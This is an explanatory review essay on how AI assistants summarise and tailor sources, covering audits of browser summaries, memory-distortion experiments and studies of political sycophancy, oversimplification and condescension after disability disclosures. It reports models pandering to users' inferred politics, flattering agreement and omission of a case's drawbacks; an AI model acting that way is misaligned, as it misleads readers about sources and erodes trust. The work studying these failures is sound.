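| Xia and colleagues | Sentences without full support | Summarise an open news article | Chrome, Edge and Comet, February–March 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 17.2% |
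| EBU | Answers with a significant issue | Answer a question about the news | ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, June–July 2025 | Journalists | 45% |
| Peters and Chin-Yee | Excess of summaries with broad conclusions | Summarise a scientific text | Ten models, 2024 to March 2025 | A coding scheme for three types of wording | −1% to 73% |
| Alessa and colleagues | Summaries with a changed tone | Summarise a review or an interview | Four older or smaller models, 2025 paper | GPT-4o-mini | 21.86% |

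Whether errors are counted by sentence or by summary has the largest effect on how accurate the assistants appear. In the sample that the researchers read by hand, browser summaries averaged about ten sentences. If each sentence had an independent 82.8% chance of being fully supported, the chance that all ten were would be 0.828¹⁰, or about 15%. The actual shares of fully supported summaries were 42.1% for Comet, 25.3% for Edge and 12.1% for Chrome. Nearly three-quarters of the summaries therefore had at least one sentence that the article didn't fully support, which sounds far worse than the broadcasters' 45%. But only 10% of the summaries, and 1% of the sentences, contained a made-up claim. The unit also changes the ranking, since Edge had the most accurate sentences but Comet had the most summaries with no faults.

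The tasks also differed: a browser summarises the page the user has open, while the assistants in the broadcasters' study had to answer a question and cite sources, which created more ways to fail. Gemini's poor result came mainly from its sourcing.

The systems were at least seven months apart, so some of the difference may be due to progress. Neither study ran its systems on the other's task, so these figures can't show how much.

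Finally, the graders had different instructions. GPT-5.5 checked whether the article supported each sentence. The journalists also considered whether an answer separated opinion from fact and gave enough context, so they could fault an answer even if every sentence was true, as in the supporter's account of the column. Broadcasters have a stake in the result, since the EBU (2025) said in its press release that it and its members were pressing regulators to enforce laws on information integrity and media pluralism. That is a reason for others to repeat the study, but journalists are still better placed than most people to notice what a news answer has left out.

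### What distorted accounts do to readers

An error does less harm if the reader catches it. *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (Sim, Eiger and Kohno, 2026) tested people who had a good chance of catching errors because they had seen the event themselves. Participants watched an animated clip of a red car that turned at a junction and hit a pedestrian. Some saw a stop sign at the junction and others saw a yield sign. One or two days later, they read a summary of the clip and took a memory test with two choices for each question.

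SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) reports results for the 328 adults who passed the attention checks. Of those whose summary had the right sign, 83.6% remembered the sign correctly, compared with 44.8% of those whose summary had the wrong one. They had paid attention to the clip, since 96.6% of answers to a question about whether it was day or night were correct. According to Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026), the effect was the same whether the researchers attributed the summary to an AI or to a person, and people who trusted AI less were no less affected.

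Guessing would produce 50%, so a score of 44.8% suggests that at least some people had adopted the sign in the summary, though the gap is small for a group of this size. People read the summary just before the memory test, which may also have made the effect look larger than it would be in ordinary life. Loftus, Miller and Burns, whose 1978 experiment was the model for this one, found that misleading information did more damage just before the test than immediately after the event.

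The researchers planted the wrong sign themselves, so the experiment shows how a specific error affects memory, but not how often models make one. To measure that, they asked ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite for 20 summaries of the clips, and 19 omitted that the car hit the pedestrian. That result comes from two short animations and a single prompt, so the browser audit is a much better guide to how models handle written news.

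An experiment PsyPost describes is closer to everyday use of assistants, because its source was a written article. Participants either read an AI summary of the article or discussed it with an AI, and in each case the AI was either honest or slipped in some false points. Participants then said whether particular points had appeared in the original. Small amounts of misinformation in the conversation could give people false memories of what the article said. This is worrying for anyone who reads a summary and then asks follow-up questions, since each answer could introduce an error.

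All these participants had seen the clip or the article. Most people who ask for a summary haven't, so they have no memory of the source to check the summary against.

Slant can influence what people decide as well as what they remember. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* reports on a later version of the study by Alessa and colleagues, with six models and a purchase experiment. Participants said they would buy a product 52.3% of the time after reading the original reviews, and 83.7% of the time after reading positive AI summaries of reviews. However, the earlier version found that few summaries made a review more positive. Only about 4% of each model's summaries turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one, while between 6% and 21% turned a positive review into a neutral one, so across all of a shop's products, such summaries could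 just as easily put buyers off.

Readers may not know that they have read an AI summary, in which case they can't make allowances for it. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes (2025)* describes an experiment with search pages whose summaries stressed either the benefits or the harms of a topic. About 20% of the participants were wrong about whether their page had contained an AI summary. The researchers suggest that the label was too small, or that some people don't have a clear idea of what AI-written text looks like.

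AI summaries can still help people learn. In two experiments, Karell, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Generating the Past*, had people read about historical events and then answer factual questions. Those who read AI-generated summaries remembered more than those who read human-written ones, even when the AI summaries were politically biased. Clear writing helps people remember facts, and a biased summary can be clear. A reader might therefore do well on a factual test and still have picked up the bias, because the test covers only what the summary included.

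## Do assistants bend their accounts towards the user's own views?

The browsers in the audit had no information about their readers. To find out whether assistants also lean towards the user's views, researchers make the same request on behalf of different people and compare the answers. Several teams have done this since 2025, and most found that answers on political subjects move towards the user's side. But most of these experiments asked the model to explain a topic or give an opinion. Hardly any gave it a text and asked what the text said, changing only the reader.

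### Five forms of slant

An account of the column about charging cars could lean towards its reader in at least five ways.

| Form | For a supporter of the charge | For a shopkeeper who opposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Leaves out the possible loss of trade | Leaves out the shorter journeys |
| Loaded wording | "A fair price for crowded streets" | "Yet another cost for drivers" |
| Altered confidence | "Traffic will fall by 15%" | "The transport office hopes traffic might fall" |
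| Added rebuttal | "Some shops may lose trade, but they would soon recover" | "Buses would get more money, but councils often spend such money elsewhere" |
| Choice of sources | Suggests a report by a clean-air campaign as further reading | Suggests a report by a traders' association |

An added rebuttal may be true, and the user may be glad to have it. It is slanted if the assistant adds it only for readers who will like it, and it is also unfaithful if they can't tell that the columnist didn't write it. The choice of sources can influence what the user reads next even when the account is fair.

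### Two weeks of real conversations

The most realistic evidence comes from people's own chats. Jain and colleagues had 38 US college students use a study chatbot running on GPT 4.1 Mini for whatever they would normally ask an assistant. Over two weeks, the students averaged 90 queries each, on subjects from recipes to thermodynamics. For each of ten issues, such as abortion, immigration and taxes, a model then explained one policy the US government could adopt, once with the student's conversation history and once without. GPT 4.1 Mini covered half the issues and Claude Sonnet 4 the other half. Students saw the two answers together, in random order, and rated how closely each matched their own politics, from 1 (very dissimilar) to 4 (very similar).

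On average, the history made no significant difference. But some students had revealed more about their politics than others, so the researchers also asked each model to guess the student's views and had the student grade the guess. GPT 4.1 Mini guessed reasonably well for 71% of the students and Claude for 45%. The history raised the rating by about 0.25 to 0.5 of a point more when the model's guess was very accurate than when the model could not guess at all.

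That shift is modest, and the task gave the models a lot of choice in what to discuss. A model that has to explain "one policy" on healthcare could describe public insurance to one student and clearer hospital prices to another, without misdescribing either. The experiment therefore shows models choosing material to suit a reader, which is quite different from misreporting a column. Chance also plays a part, since students gave the two answers different ratings in 48% of the pairs even though the history had no average effect.

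Agreement in personal advice rose more readily. Jain and colleagues took ten situations in which Reddit users had judged the person asking to be in the wrong, and counted how often a model did not suggest that the person was at fault. Adding a memory profile distilled from the student's chats raised that rate by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. For Llama 4 Scout, even conversations that contained nothing about the user raised the rate by 15 points. Mirroring someone's politics seems to require some idea of what those politics are, so a test of flattery is a poor guide to whether a model will do it.

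### Users who argue their case

A user who argues politics with a chatbot gives it far more evidence of their views. For *AI Pandering* (2026), Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.2 play five Americans, from a populist right-wing activist to an anti-establishment progressive, who discussed immigration, elections and vaccines with ChatGPT-4o and Grok. Each could be confrontational, curious or sympathetic. These simulated users never named their ideology, but they hardly hid it, since they were instructed to argue for particular positions and win the chatbot over.

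The chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60–90% of conversations, but this figure may overstate how much they pandered. One of the study's measures of agreement was the simulated user's own verdict. It ended the chat with one codeword if it judged that it had persuaded the chatbot, and another if it had given up. A chatbot could also agree with some of the positions without pandering. For example, the populist believed that people have a right to question official medical claims, and the mainstream conservative thought that both parties should be able to trust elections.

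The follow-up questions are better evidence because their wording never changed. At the end of the political conversations, the researchers asked questions such as how confident we can be, from 0 to 100, that the 2020 elections were secure. The answers varied with the user's politics. Asked whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 presidential election, ChatGPT gave a plain no to the most conservative user about 60–70% of the time, compared with over 85% for the centrist and liberal users. The other answers to conservatives typically mentioned "concerns" or "allegations" before saying that investigators had found no evidence.

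But ChatGPT's answers hardly varied when it was asked what mainly causes global warming, or whether vaccines do more harm than good. Bisbee and colleagues suggest that the chatbots adjust their language where a question leaves room to hedge. The column's forecast leaves plenty of room, since an assistant can write that the transport office "predicts", "expects" or "hopes for" a 15% fall, and few readers would notice which verb it used.

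The chatbots also recommended different news outlets to different users. The two conservative users got 95% of Grok's recommendations of outlets classed as right-wing by AllSides, an organisation that rates media bias. The two liberal users got 81% of its recommendations of left-wing outlets. Grok's book recommendations were just as divided, with 98% of those for the left-wing writer Naomi Klein going to the progressive activist. ChatGPT's book lists were more mixed, but it recommended health-food and vegan restaurants to the activist far more often than to anyone else, which suggests that it had inferred a type of person as well as a set of opinions.

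Bisbee and colleagues call their estimates an upper bound, because the simulated users expressed their politics more clearly and consistently than most people would. The students in the other experiment mostly talked about subjects other than politics, and the effect on their answers was much smaller.

### A label or a stored profile

Some models adapt to a user who has expressed no opinion. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, asked six models survey questions, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and changed only who was asking. With no introduction, the models answered more like Democrats than Republicans on 70–77% of the 500 most partisan questions. When the question began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", the share fell to 14–43%. An introduction from a progressive Democrat raised it only to 85–93%.

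By Törnberg and Schimmel's main measure, the models' answers shifted about eight times as far to the right as to the left. One reason may be that answers already close to the Democratic end had little room to move further left. The researchers also suspect that the models had adapted before anyone mentioned a party. For 30 of the questions, they asked the models which answer the person asking wanted to hear. When the person gave no introduction, the models chose the Democratic option 75% of the time, close to the 87% for a self-described progressive.

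The researchers caution that a model's report about itself may not reflect what drives its answers. If they are right, though, a model that is told nothing about the reader still assumes one, which would complicate the baseline from the browser audit. However, a survey question looks like it came from a pollster, while a request to summarise a web page may not suggest anyone in particular.

Memory features can carry a user's views into conversations about other subjects. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, tested this in ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-4o. They cite earlier research in which models changed the sentiment of their answers about public figures when given the user's political affiliation. In their own experiment, they gave ChatGPT four views typical of either Republican or Democratic voters, on guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination,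 without stating an affiliation. They entered these views through either custom instructions or memory, then asked eight questions on other subjects in new chats.

The answers for the Republican persona used "economy" and "local" more often, while those for the Democratic persona used "democracy" and "global" more often. Custom instructions and memory had similar effects. The answers for the Democratic persona with custom instructions were closest to those for an account with no persona, which fits what Törnberg and Schimmel found. With only eight questions, some of these differences could be chance, but few other experiments have used the product's own features. Memory was also hard to fill. ChatGPT stored nothing when the researchers repeated their statements up to ten times, and it recorded a view on abortion only after eight messages of discussion.

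*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models with a written profile of the user, past conversations, both or neither, to separate the effects of the two. A model judge scored each answer from 0 to 100, with lower scores for more drift towards the user's preferences.

| Model | No information | Profile | Past conversations | Both |
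|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 99.5 | 64.6 | 71.9 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.2 | 10.3 | 72.9 | 20.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.0 | 1.2 | 52.1 | 12.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.1 | 0.9 | 44.8 | 0.4 |

The profile hurt performance more than the conversations did in 12 of the 13 models. When the researchers reversed the preference in the profile, 94.8% of the answers flipped, so the models were responding to the profile's content and not just its presence. Asking the models to consider first whether they needed the personal information helped somewhat. When Gemini 2.5 Pro had both the profile and the conversations, this raised its score from 0.4 to 21.0.

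The profiles also led to omissions. In a separate test with open-ended requests for advice, GPT-5.4 mentioned 87.4% of the options that would be useful to a given person when it had no information about them, but only 34.2% when it had their profile.

The drift scores should be treated with some caution, however. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only about 50 when they had no profile to follow, so the judge was probably penalising something besides tailoring. Also, following a user's preference is often the right thing to do.

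Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) at Meta dealt with that second problem in *From Preference Data to Personalization* by counting only inappropriate agreement, where a model endorses something it should have challenged. They wrote 3,298 messages designed to elicit sycophancy and sent them to 14 models. Putting a matching profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. This is much smaller than the figures from Wang and colleagues, and probably a better guide to how often a profile causes such agreement.

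A conversation from a different persona also raised inappropriate agreement, whereas a long, impersonal analytical text lowered it slightly. Some apparent adaptation to a particular user may therefore be a reaction to personal conversation in general. Emotional closeness and independence of judgement don't always change together, either. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) tested nine models and found that personalization's effect on a model's independence depends on the role it is playing.

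### The same text for different readers

None of the experiments so far gave the model a source to explain. A model that tells a conservative what it "thinks" about taxes has no text to misrepresent. When it has to explain the column, it has much less freedom in what it says, and anyone can check its account against the original.

*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng et al., 2026) comes closest to the experiment needed to answer this question. The researchers used GPT-4.1 to write 450 short news items, each with evidence for both sides of a policy question. In one, stricter air-quality standards have led to a 22% rise in new renewable-energy projects, while factories are spending 12% more on compliance. Thirteen models commented on each item. The researchers kept the item the same but added a description of the reader, an opinion from the reader, both or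 neither. Three model judges then rated each comment from −10 (far left) to 10 (far right).

All 13 models shifted towards the politics suggested by a description of the user, by up to 9.0 points to the right and 7.0 to the left. Unlike in the survey experiment, the shifts were large in both directions. Models that shifted most in response to a description tended to shift least in response to a stated opinion. Llama 3.3 70B responded weakly to descriptions and strongly to opinions, while Kimi K2.5 responded strongly to descriptions and on average moved away from the user's stated opinion. When a user whose description fitted a committed conservative argued for a left-wing position, Kimi K2.5 still moved 6.9 points to the right. Users who explain their views to an assistant may therefore still get answers slanted towards the politics their description suggests.

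The judges also marked comments that left out one side's facts or arguments, and comments that treated one position as the only defensible one.

| What the model knew about the reader | Left out one side | Treated one position as the only defensible one |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9% | 18% |
| Description | 20% | 30% |
| Opinion | 28% | 38% |
| Both | 39% | 49% |

This is the best evidence so far that models more often leave out a case's drawbacks, as the supporter's account of the column did, when they have information about the reader. The figures for descriptions are more worrying than they look, because most of the comments still appeared balanced after shifting a long way politically. A reader would have had little reason to suspect the shift.

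But Fu and colleagues asked the model for an opinion on the news item, not a report of its contents. Their instructions also told the model that it was writing for this user and forbade it to mention the user's background. It would be reasonable to read that as permission to slant the comment towards the user's views. Where the user gave an opinion, it appeared directly below the news item, so some comments may have addressed the opinion as much as the news. On a sample of 100 comments, the judges' scores had a correlation of only 0.626 with human ratings.

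Another experiment, reported in *Left, Right, or Center?* (Kennedy, Parker and colleagues, 2026), did not give the models a reader to write for. Nine models summarised 1,000 news articles in four ways: faithfully, and from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing perspective. Gemini 3 Pro then labelled the summaries. It labelled 95.3% of Grok 4's left-wing summaries as left-wing and 83.4% of its right-wing ones as right-wing. The figures were 84.5% and 61.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 51.9% and 32.4% for DeepSeek V3.2. Gemini usually labelled the summaries that missed their intended perspective as centrist, and hardly ever as the opposite side.

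Some assistants can therefore slant a summary very effectively when asked. But the supporter and the shopkeeper asked only what was in the column, and this experiment doesn't show that a model would treat their politics as an unspoken request for a slanted summary. It is also weak evidence of how faithful the "faithful" summaries were. The researchers compared the summaries' labels with those of the original articles, but when the nine models labelled original articles, the best was right only 48% of the time.

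Checking only the facts would probably miss this kind of slant. *LLMPEDIA* (2026) compares encyclopedia articles that a model wrote as a left-leaning, neutral or conservative editor. GPT-5-mini's articles on the Malay people covered the same facts, but the left-leaning version contained 13 terms from a list associated with left-wing framing, compared with 2 in the neutral version. Changing the editor affected the articles' emphasis but not their accuracy.

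Two other projects gave a model both a text and a profile of its reader. Wen and colleagues varied the reader of their fact-checks, but their profiles covered demographics, news habits and ways of thinking. They measured whether simulated readers preferred the result, not whether it leaned towards those readers' politics. *ReLay* (2026) personalised plain-language summaries and recorded no cases of bias reinforcement when GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 worked from a reader's profile. This is encouraging and suggests that not every profile produces slant. But plain-language summaries usually explain medical or scientific material, to which a reader's opinions may be less relevant than they are to a column about traffic.

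Researchers could test this directly by giving a model the column, asking "What does this say?" and changing only what the model knows about the reader's politics. Until someone runs that experiment on a good range of texts, the evidence that assistants bend their reports of a source comes from their behaviour in related tasks. They seem likely to do so to some extent, especially by omission, since that requires no false sentence. The effect is probably smaller than in the commentaries, because a direct question about a text leaves the model less discretion.

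### Do chatbots pull people towards the middle?

A well-known analysis seems to count against the idea that assistants bend their accounts towards the user's views. In *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, the *Financial Times* journalist John Burn-Murdoch tested popular chatbots against tens of thousands of survey responses on policy and society, and found that all of them nudge people away from the most extreme positions. The news site Hvylya reports that Grok pulled users towards the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek pulled them towards the centre-left. Others dispute the method, and UnHerd (2026) called the analysis "at best, questionable".

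Even if Burn-Murdoch is right, a chatbot can moderate its users' views and mirror them at the same time. Suppose that, on a scale from −10 (left) to 10 (right), a model's answer to a question sits at −2 when it doesn't know the user's politics, and at 3 when the user is at 8. The answer has moved five points towards the user but is still five points closer to the middle than the user is. It would count as moderation in Burn-Murdoch's analysis and as mirroring in an experiment like Törnberg and Schimmel's.

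A model that pulls everything towards the middle will misreport a radical pamphlet, even if this may be good for the reader's politics. The browser summaries Xia and colleagues examined tended to soften partisan articles without knowing who was reading. A left-wing reader and a right-wing reader could both get accounts that are milder than the pamphlet itself but still differ from each other.

The newest assistants may behave differently. The most recent models that Wang and colleagues tested were GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger ones. The earlier results show no steady trend that would help predict how these new models behave. A stored profile had no significant effect on GPT 5.1 in the advice experiment, but the later GPT-5.4 followed its profiles closely, and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini followed them much less closely.

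## Does adapting to what the reader knows lose part of the source?

Nearly everyone accepts tailoring an account to the reader's age, expertise or purpose. A twelve-year-old and a transport planner need different words for the same charge on cars, and supplying them is very different from telling each reader what suits their politics. *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025) reports that readers understood expert texts significantly better after a model had simplified them with as little loss as possible, but cautions that this is no panacea.

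"As little as possible" is still something, and readers who need the simple version are poorly placed to notice what it lacks.

### Losing a claim in three steps

Simplification often wears a claim down gradually. The column cites a forecast that traffic will fall by 15% if the city charges cars. A model could bring that down to a child's level like this:

| Step | Wording | What has gone |
|---|---|---|
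| The column | The transport office forecasts that traffic will fall by 15% if the city charges cars. | Nothing |
| A looser term | Experts say there will be 15% fewer cars if drivers have to pay. | Who made the forecast, and the difference between traffic and cars |
| A cut for length | There will be fewer cars if drivers have to pay. | The figure, and any sign that this is a forecast |
| A flat claim | There will be fewer cars. | The condition |

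Each version is only a little looser than the one before, but the last is a promise that neither the columnist nor the transport office made.

Replacing a technical term can lose content even when the new word is accurate. In *JEBS* (2025), a set of tasks in which models simplify individual medical terms, the models usually found good synonyms but still lost information. More general words made the text much simpler, with a similar loss of information. When the models explained a term instead of replacing it, they sometimes introduced new jargon.

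*From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) found that once a model's rewrite had made a text more certain than its source, later rewrites rarely reversed the change. The study had models rewrite scientific and medical texts several times and compared the certainty of each version with that of the original. With one Claude 4.5 model, the share of texts that were about as certain as their source fell steadily with each rewrite, while with GPT-5.4-nano it stayed roughly level. A model that works from the previous version has no record of a "may" that an earlier rewrite removed. Someone who asks for a simpler explanation, and then a simpler one still, is therefore better off if the assistant goes back to the source each time.

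The account for the child avoided all this by leaving the forecast out. It doesn't overstate the column, but it makes "the writer says trips would be quicker" sound like a hunch, when the columnist had an official forecast to support it. A child who used the account in a classroom debate would have the columnist's claims but none of the evidence.

### Models and human experts

How much models lose depends partly on what people ask them to do. In *Making Knowledge Accessible*, Githinji, Melliou and colleagues (2025) gave two mid-sized models, Mistral-Small 3 24B and Qwen 2.5 32B, a public set of 750 medical abstracts that human experts had already put into plain language. The models had to work sentence by sentence and were told not to summarise.

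| | Human experts | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity in meaning to the original (BERTScore, maximum 1) | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Overlap in vocabulary with the original (maximum 1) | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| Length compared with the original | 109% | 83% | 85% |
| US school grade needed to read it (Flesch–Kincaid) | 12.7 | 11.8 | 11.5 |

Mistral kept more of the technical vocabulary and matched the experts on similarity in meaning. Qwen replaced more of the terms, and its meaning was slightly further from the originals. These differences are small, but BERTScore is a coarse measure for this purpose. It compares the words of two texts one by one and averages the results, so changing a single "may" to "does" hardly affects the score.

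The lengths differ more. The experts made the abstracts longer, as one would expect when terms are explained, and both models made them about a sixth shorter. But the researchers had told the models to be concise, to remove confidence intervals and p-values, and to delete sentences meant only for scientists if the rest made sense without them. A confidence interval gives the range of results that fit the data reasonably well. Without it, "the drug cut deaths by 20%" reads the same whether the range ran from 18% to 22% or from 1% to 39%. Most lay readers don't want the statistics, but an expert could convey the uncertainty in words, such as "probably by about a fifth, though the true figure could be much smaller". The researchers therefore asked for some of the loss, as do users who tell an assistant to "keep it short and skip the numbers".

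Readers may also like a less precise version. For *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries*, Im and Färber (2026) had GPT-4o-mini simplify summaries of computer-science papers and showed both versions to readers from other scientific and technical fields. The readers found the simplified version easier to understand in 73 of 92 comparisons. Computer scientists then edited 47 of the simplified summaries, following guidelines to keep technical terms needed for accuracy and to preserve the strength of the claims. In one, they changed "computer-based dictionary" back to "computational lexicon".

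Other changes in the published examples matter more than that correction. In one original, a system uses an "arbitrary threshold" to sort good machine translations from bad ones. GPT-4o-mini changed this to "a chosen limit", which leaves out that there was no particular reason for the cut-off. Another original reports an F1 score of 86.6%, a measure that combines two kinds of error. The model called it "accuracy", which is a different measure, and added that the system had "performed quite well".

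Readers from another field could hardly have spotted any of this, and the comparison measured how easy a summary felt, not what they learned from it. Nobody has shown the experts' versions to the same kind of reader, so it isn't clear how much harder the extra precision makes them to read. They were about one school grade harder by the Flesch–Kincaid formula.

### Rewrites that add things

An adapted text can also please its reader by adding material. *StoryLens* (Cui, Mei and colleagues, 2026) studied this in fiction adapted to readers' tastes rather than their knowledge. In a pilot study, ten people rated passages from eight books in three versions: the original, a rewrite in a style the reader liked, and an enriched rewrite that also used earlier parts of the story to add detail.

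| Version | Satisfaction | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.43 | 4.62 |
| Adapted style | 3.51 | 4.46 |
| Enriched | 4.27 | 4.41 |

Readers were most satisfied with the enriched version. The original scored highest for fidelity, but the gap of 0.21 looks small and may be noise, since some of the ten raters gave the original less than full marks for fidelity to itself.

The result also depends on what counts as unfaithful. The automated check that Cui and colleagues built for their larger experiments accepts an addition if it fits the story and contradicts nothing in it, so a rewrite may add the smell of baking bread to a kitchen when the passage doesn't mention it. For a reader interested in commerce, the enriched *Robinson Crusoe* has Crusoe size up the wreck like a merchant in an abandoned warehouse and fear a "catastrophic loss of equity" when his raft nearly tips over. Such additions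 can be fun in a novel, but by the same standard an assistant's account of the column could include an invented story about the columnist's own bus stuck behind a queue of cars, because the story would fit the column.

### Choosing what this reader needs

Selecting from the source to suit a reader's purpose is easier to defend than adding to it. An hour-long meeting has no single correct summary, because the engineer and the person who controls the budget need different parts. Kirstein, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE*, split the work into stages. GPT-4o first extracted separate facts from the transcript. It then answered nine questions about the reader, covering topics such as expertise, knowledge gaps and responsibilities, and used the answers to decide which facts to keep. Finally, it planned and wrote the summary, which was limited to the extracted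 facts.

Five annotators compared 20 sets of summaries, each set written for a described reader. Summaries made with SCOPE, the method that uses the nine questions, had a median rank of first. Those from a model told to play the reader came second, and those from a model told only to write for the reader came third. The annotators also rated SCOPE's summaries the most factual.

Kirstein and colleagues report that this personalisation did not reduce general quality. Their figures for simulated meetings support this, as the median scores for made-up content and for omissions were the same with and without it. For transcripts of human meetings, however, both medians worsened from 1 to 2 on a five-point scale. Untailored summaries that GPT-4o wrote in one step were worse still, scoring 3 on both measures, so extracting the facts first probably improved faithfulness more than the tailoring reduced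 it. Some extra omissions are also to be expected when the aim is to leave out what the reader doesn't need.

Those annotators judged on behalf of imagined readers. For *Information Satisfaction* (2026), Cachola, Kriz and colleagues recruited 20 real readers, including researchers, nurses and students, who asked 140 questions from their own work. For each question, each of two models summarised the same ten paper abstracts twice, once with a description of the reader's background and once without. The reader then chose between the four summaries in a knockout tournament.

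Summaries written for the reader's background won 63.2% of the finals that had a winner. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote both summaries, the odds favoured the tailored one by almost two to one, but those odds fell by more than half when Llama 3.3 70B, the weaker model, wrote the tailored one instead. Knowing who the reader is seems to help only a model that can use the information well. The study measured which summary met the reader's needs, so a tailored summary could have won even if it misreported an abstract.

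### Simplification nobody asked for

The people in these studies wanted help with a text or had agreed to receive it. An assistant may also decide, without being asked, that a user needs something simpler. Upadhyay, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *I Am Not a Kiddo!*, gave five open models 500 technical questions from ten fields, with and without a mention of the user's disability. Using 26 different mentions produced 65,000 pairs of answers. Some mentions were a single sentence before the question, such as "I use a wheelchair for mobility." Others came from an earlier request in the same chat, such as one for help with a screen reader.

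Asked to derive the Black–Scholes equation, which is used in finance to price options, the model worked through the derivation line by line when the user had made no mention of a screen reader. When the user had first asked about settings for JAWS, a program that reads the screen aloud, the model gave no equations. It compared an option to an insurance policy and offered to go through the mathematics, which the user had already requested. Screen readers can read equations aloud if they are formatted correctly, so changing the format would have been more useful than leaving the equations out.

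In one of the worst cases, a user who mentioned writing code by voice asked how a class of blood-pressure drugs works and got an answer as technical as the one given without that disclosure.

On average, 69.5% of the rigorous content in the ordinary answer had no close match in the answer that followed a disclosure of disability. The disclosure can't account for all of that difference. The researchers generated each answer only once, and a model's answers to the same question vary. Their measures also count content that disappeared and ignore content that was added, so chance variation alone would produce an apparent loss. The study doesn't compare two ordinary answers, which would show how large that loss is.

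Two other results are more convincing. People with relevant backgrounds preferred the ordinary answer in 82.4% of trials. The reading level could have risen or fallen after a disclosure, and it fell by 0.85 of a school grade. The effect is probably real, but nobody knows its size.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 also behaved this way, but they were tested on questions chosen because the open models had done badly on them. The results therefore show that commercial assistants can behave this way, but not that they often do. Ten of the 30 worst commercial cases involved users who had said they were deaf or hard of hearing, even though someone who relies on captions can read a page of physics as well as anyone else. Only two involved blind users.

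The same habit would distort an assistant's account of a source, though this experiment did not include one. A blind economist who asks an assistant to explain a paper could get a beginner's version and assume that the paper itself had little substance.

### Why readability scores miss the loss

Developers often check the level of a text with a readability formula, and the Flesch–Kincaid formula is among the most common:

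grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

The reading-level formula doesn't measure meaning. "Some shops may lose trade" and "All shops will lose trade" get the same score because both consist of five one-syllable words. The formula doesn't measure mathematics either. In the Black–Scholes example, the density of mathematical notation fell to a fortieth of its original level, while the reading level only fell from grade 14.2 to grade 11.8. Across the whole study, physics answers lost the most by the researchers' combined index but had one of the smallest drops in reading level. The models had removed the notation and left sentences of about the same length.

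More elaborate measures can also fail. Cachola and colleagues had a model rewrite summaries for a different audience than the one they were written for, and several scores from model judges went up.

### When adapting the level costs little

An assistant loses the least of a source when it adapts to what the user asked for rather than to a guess about who they are. A user's disability, age or job title is weak evidence of how much they want to know about a particular paper. If they haven't said, the assistant can change the format freely and match the level of the content to the question.

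Explaining a difficult term when it first appears and then continuing to use it also helps, as the computer scientists' edits suggest. The explanation adds words, so a strict length limit makes this harder.

The assistant can also say what it left out. The child's account needs only one more sentence: "The writer also talks about how much traffic might drop and whether the air would get cleaner." A twelve-year-old can follow that sentence, it adds nothing that isn't in the column, and it gives the child two things to ask about.

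Letting readers choose the level of complexity removes much of the guesswork about what they know. Panigrahi and August (2026), in *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose*, gave 16 people, mostly from research and technical backgrounds, a chat window with a slider for five levels of complexity. Thirteen of them valued the control. In an ordinary chat window, seven participants typed the level they wanted.

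However, the models were not very good at producing these levels. Panigrahi and August asked several to answer 98 scientific questions for five audiences, from a college student to a senior researcher. The best model for jargon used more of it with each more expert audience for only 46% of the questions, and the best model for information gave more of it each time for 43%. When the audiences were spread further apart, from a child to an expert, the best results rose to 80% for jargon but only 51% for information. Two or three well-separated levels would probably serve readers better than five. The top setting should be the source itself, with the relevant passage quoted or linked, because a reader who moves the slider to "expert" can't count on getting more of the content.

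## Should an assistant report an opposing argument as it was made or make it stronger?

In the column about charging cars, the columnist lists some benefits of a charge and admits that some shops may lose trade, but never explains why the benefits are worth the loss. When the shopkeeper asks for the argument, an assistant can report it without that explanation or add the best reason it can find. Adding a reason looks generous, and many people think fairness to an opponent requires it, but others think it is a way of not listening to what the opponent said.

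### Four ways to be fair to an argument

When a remark could mean more than one thing, the principle of charity is to choose the most sensible of the plausible readings. *A New Approach to Charity* describes this as a kind of translation within one language. We normally assume that our neighbours use words as we do, but we make an exception when they seem to mean something else by a word such as "cool". The columnist's "shorter" journeys could be shorter in miles or in minutes. A charge doesn't change how far people live from their destinations, so the charitable reading is minutes, and the account for the twelve-year-old rightly said "quicker".

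Anatol Rapoport, a social psychologist and game theorist, drew up rules for criticising an opponent, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett later restated. The Marginalian's *How to Criticize with Kindness* (2014) reprints Dennett's version:

1. Restate the other person's position so well that they say, "Thanks, I wish I'd thought of putting it that way."
2. List the points on which you agree, especially any that are not widely accepted.
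3. Mention anything you have learned from them.
4. Only then criticise.

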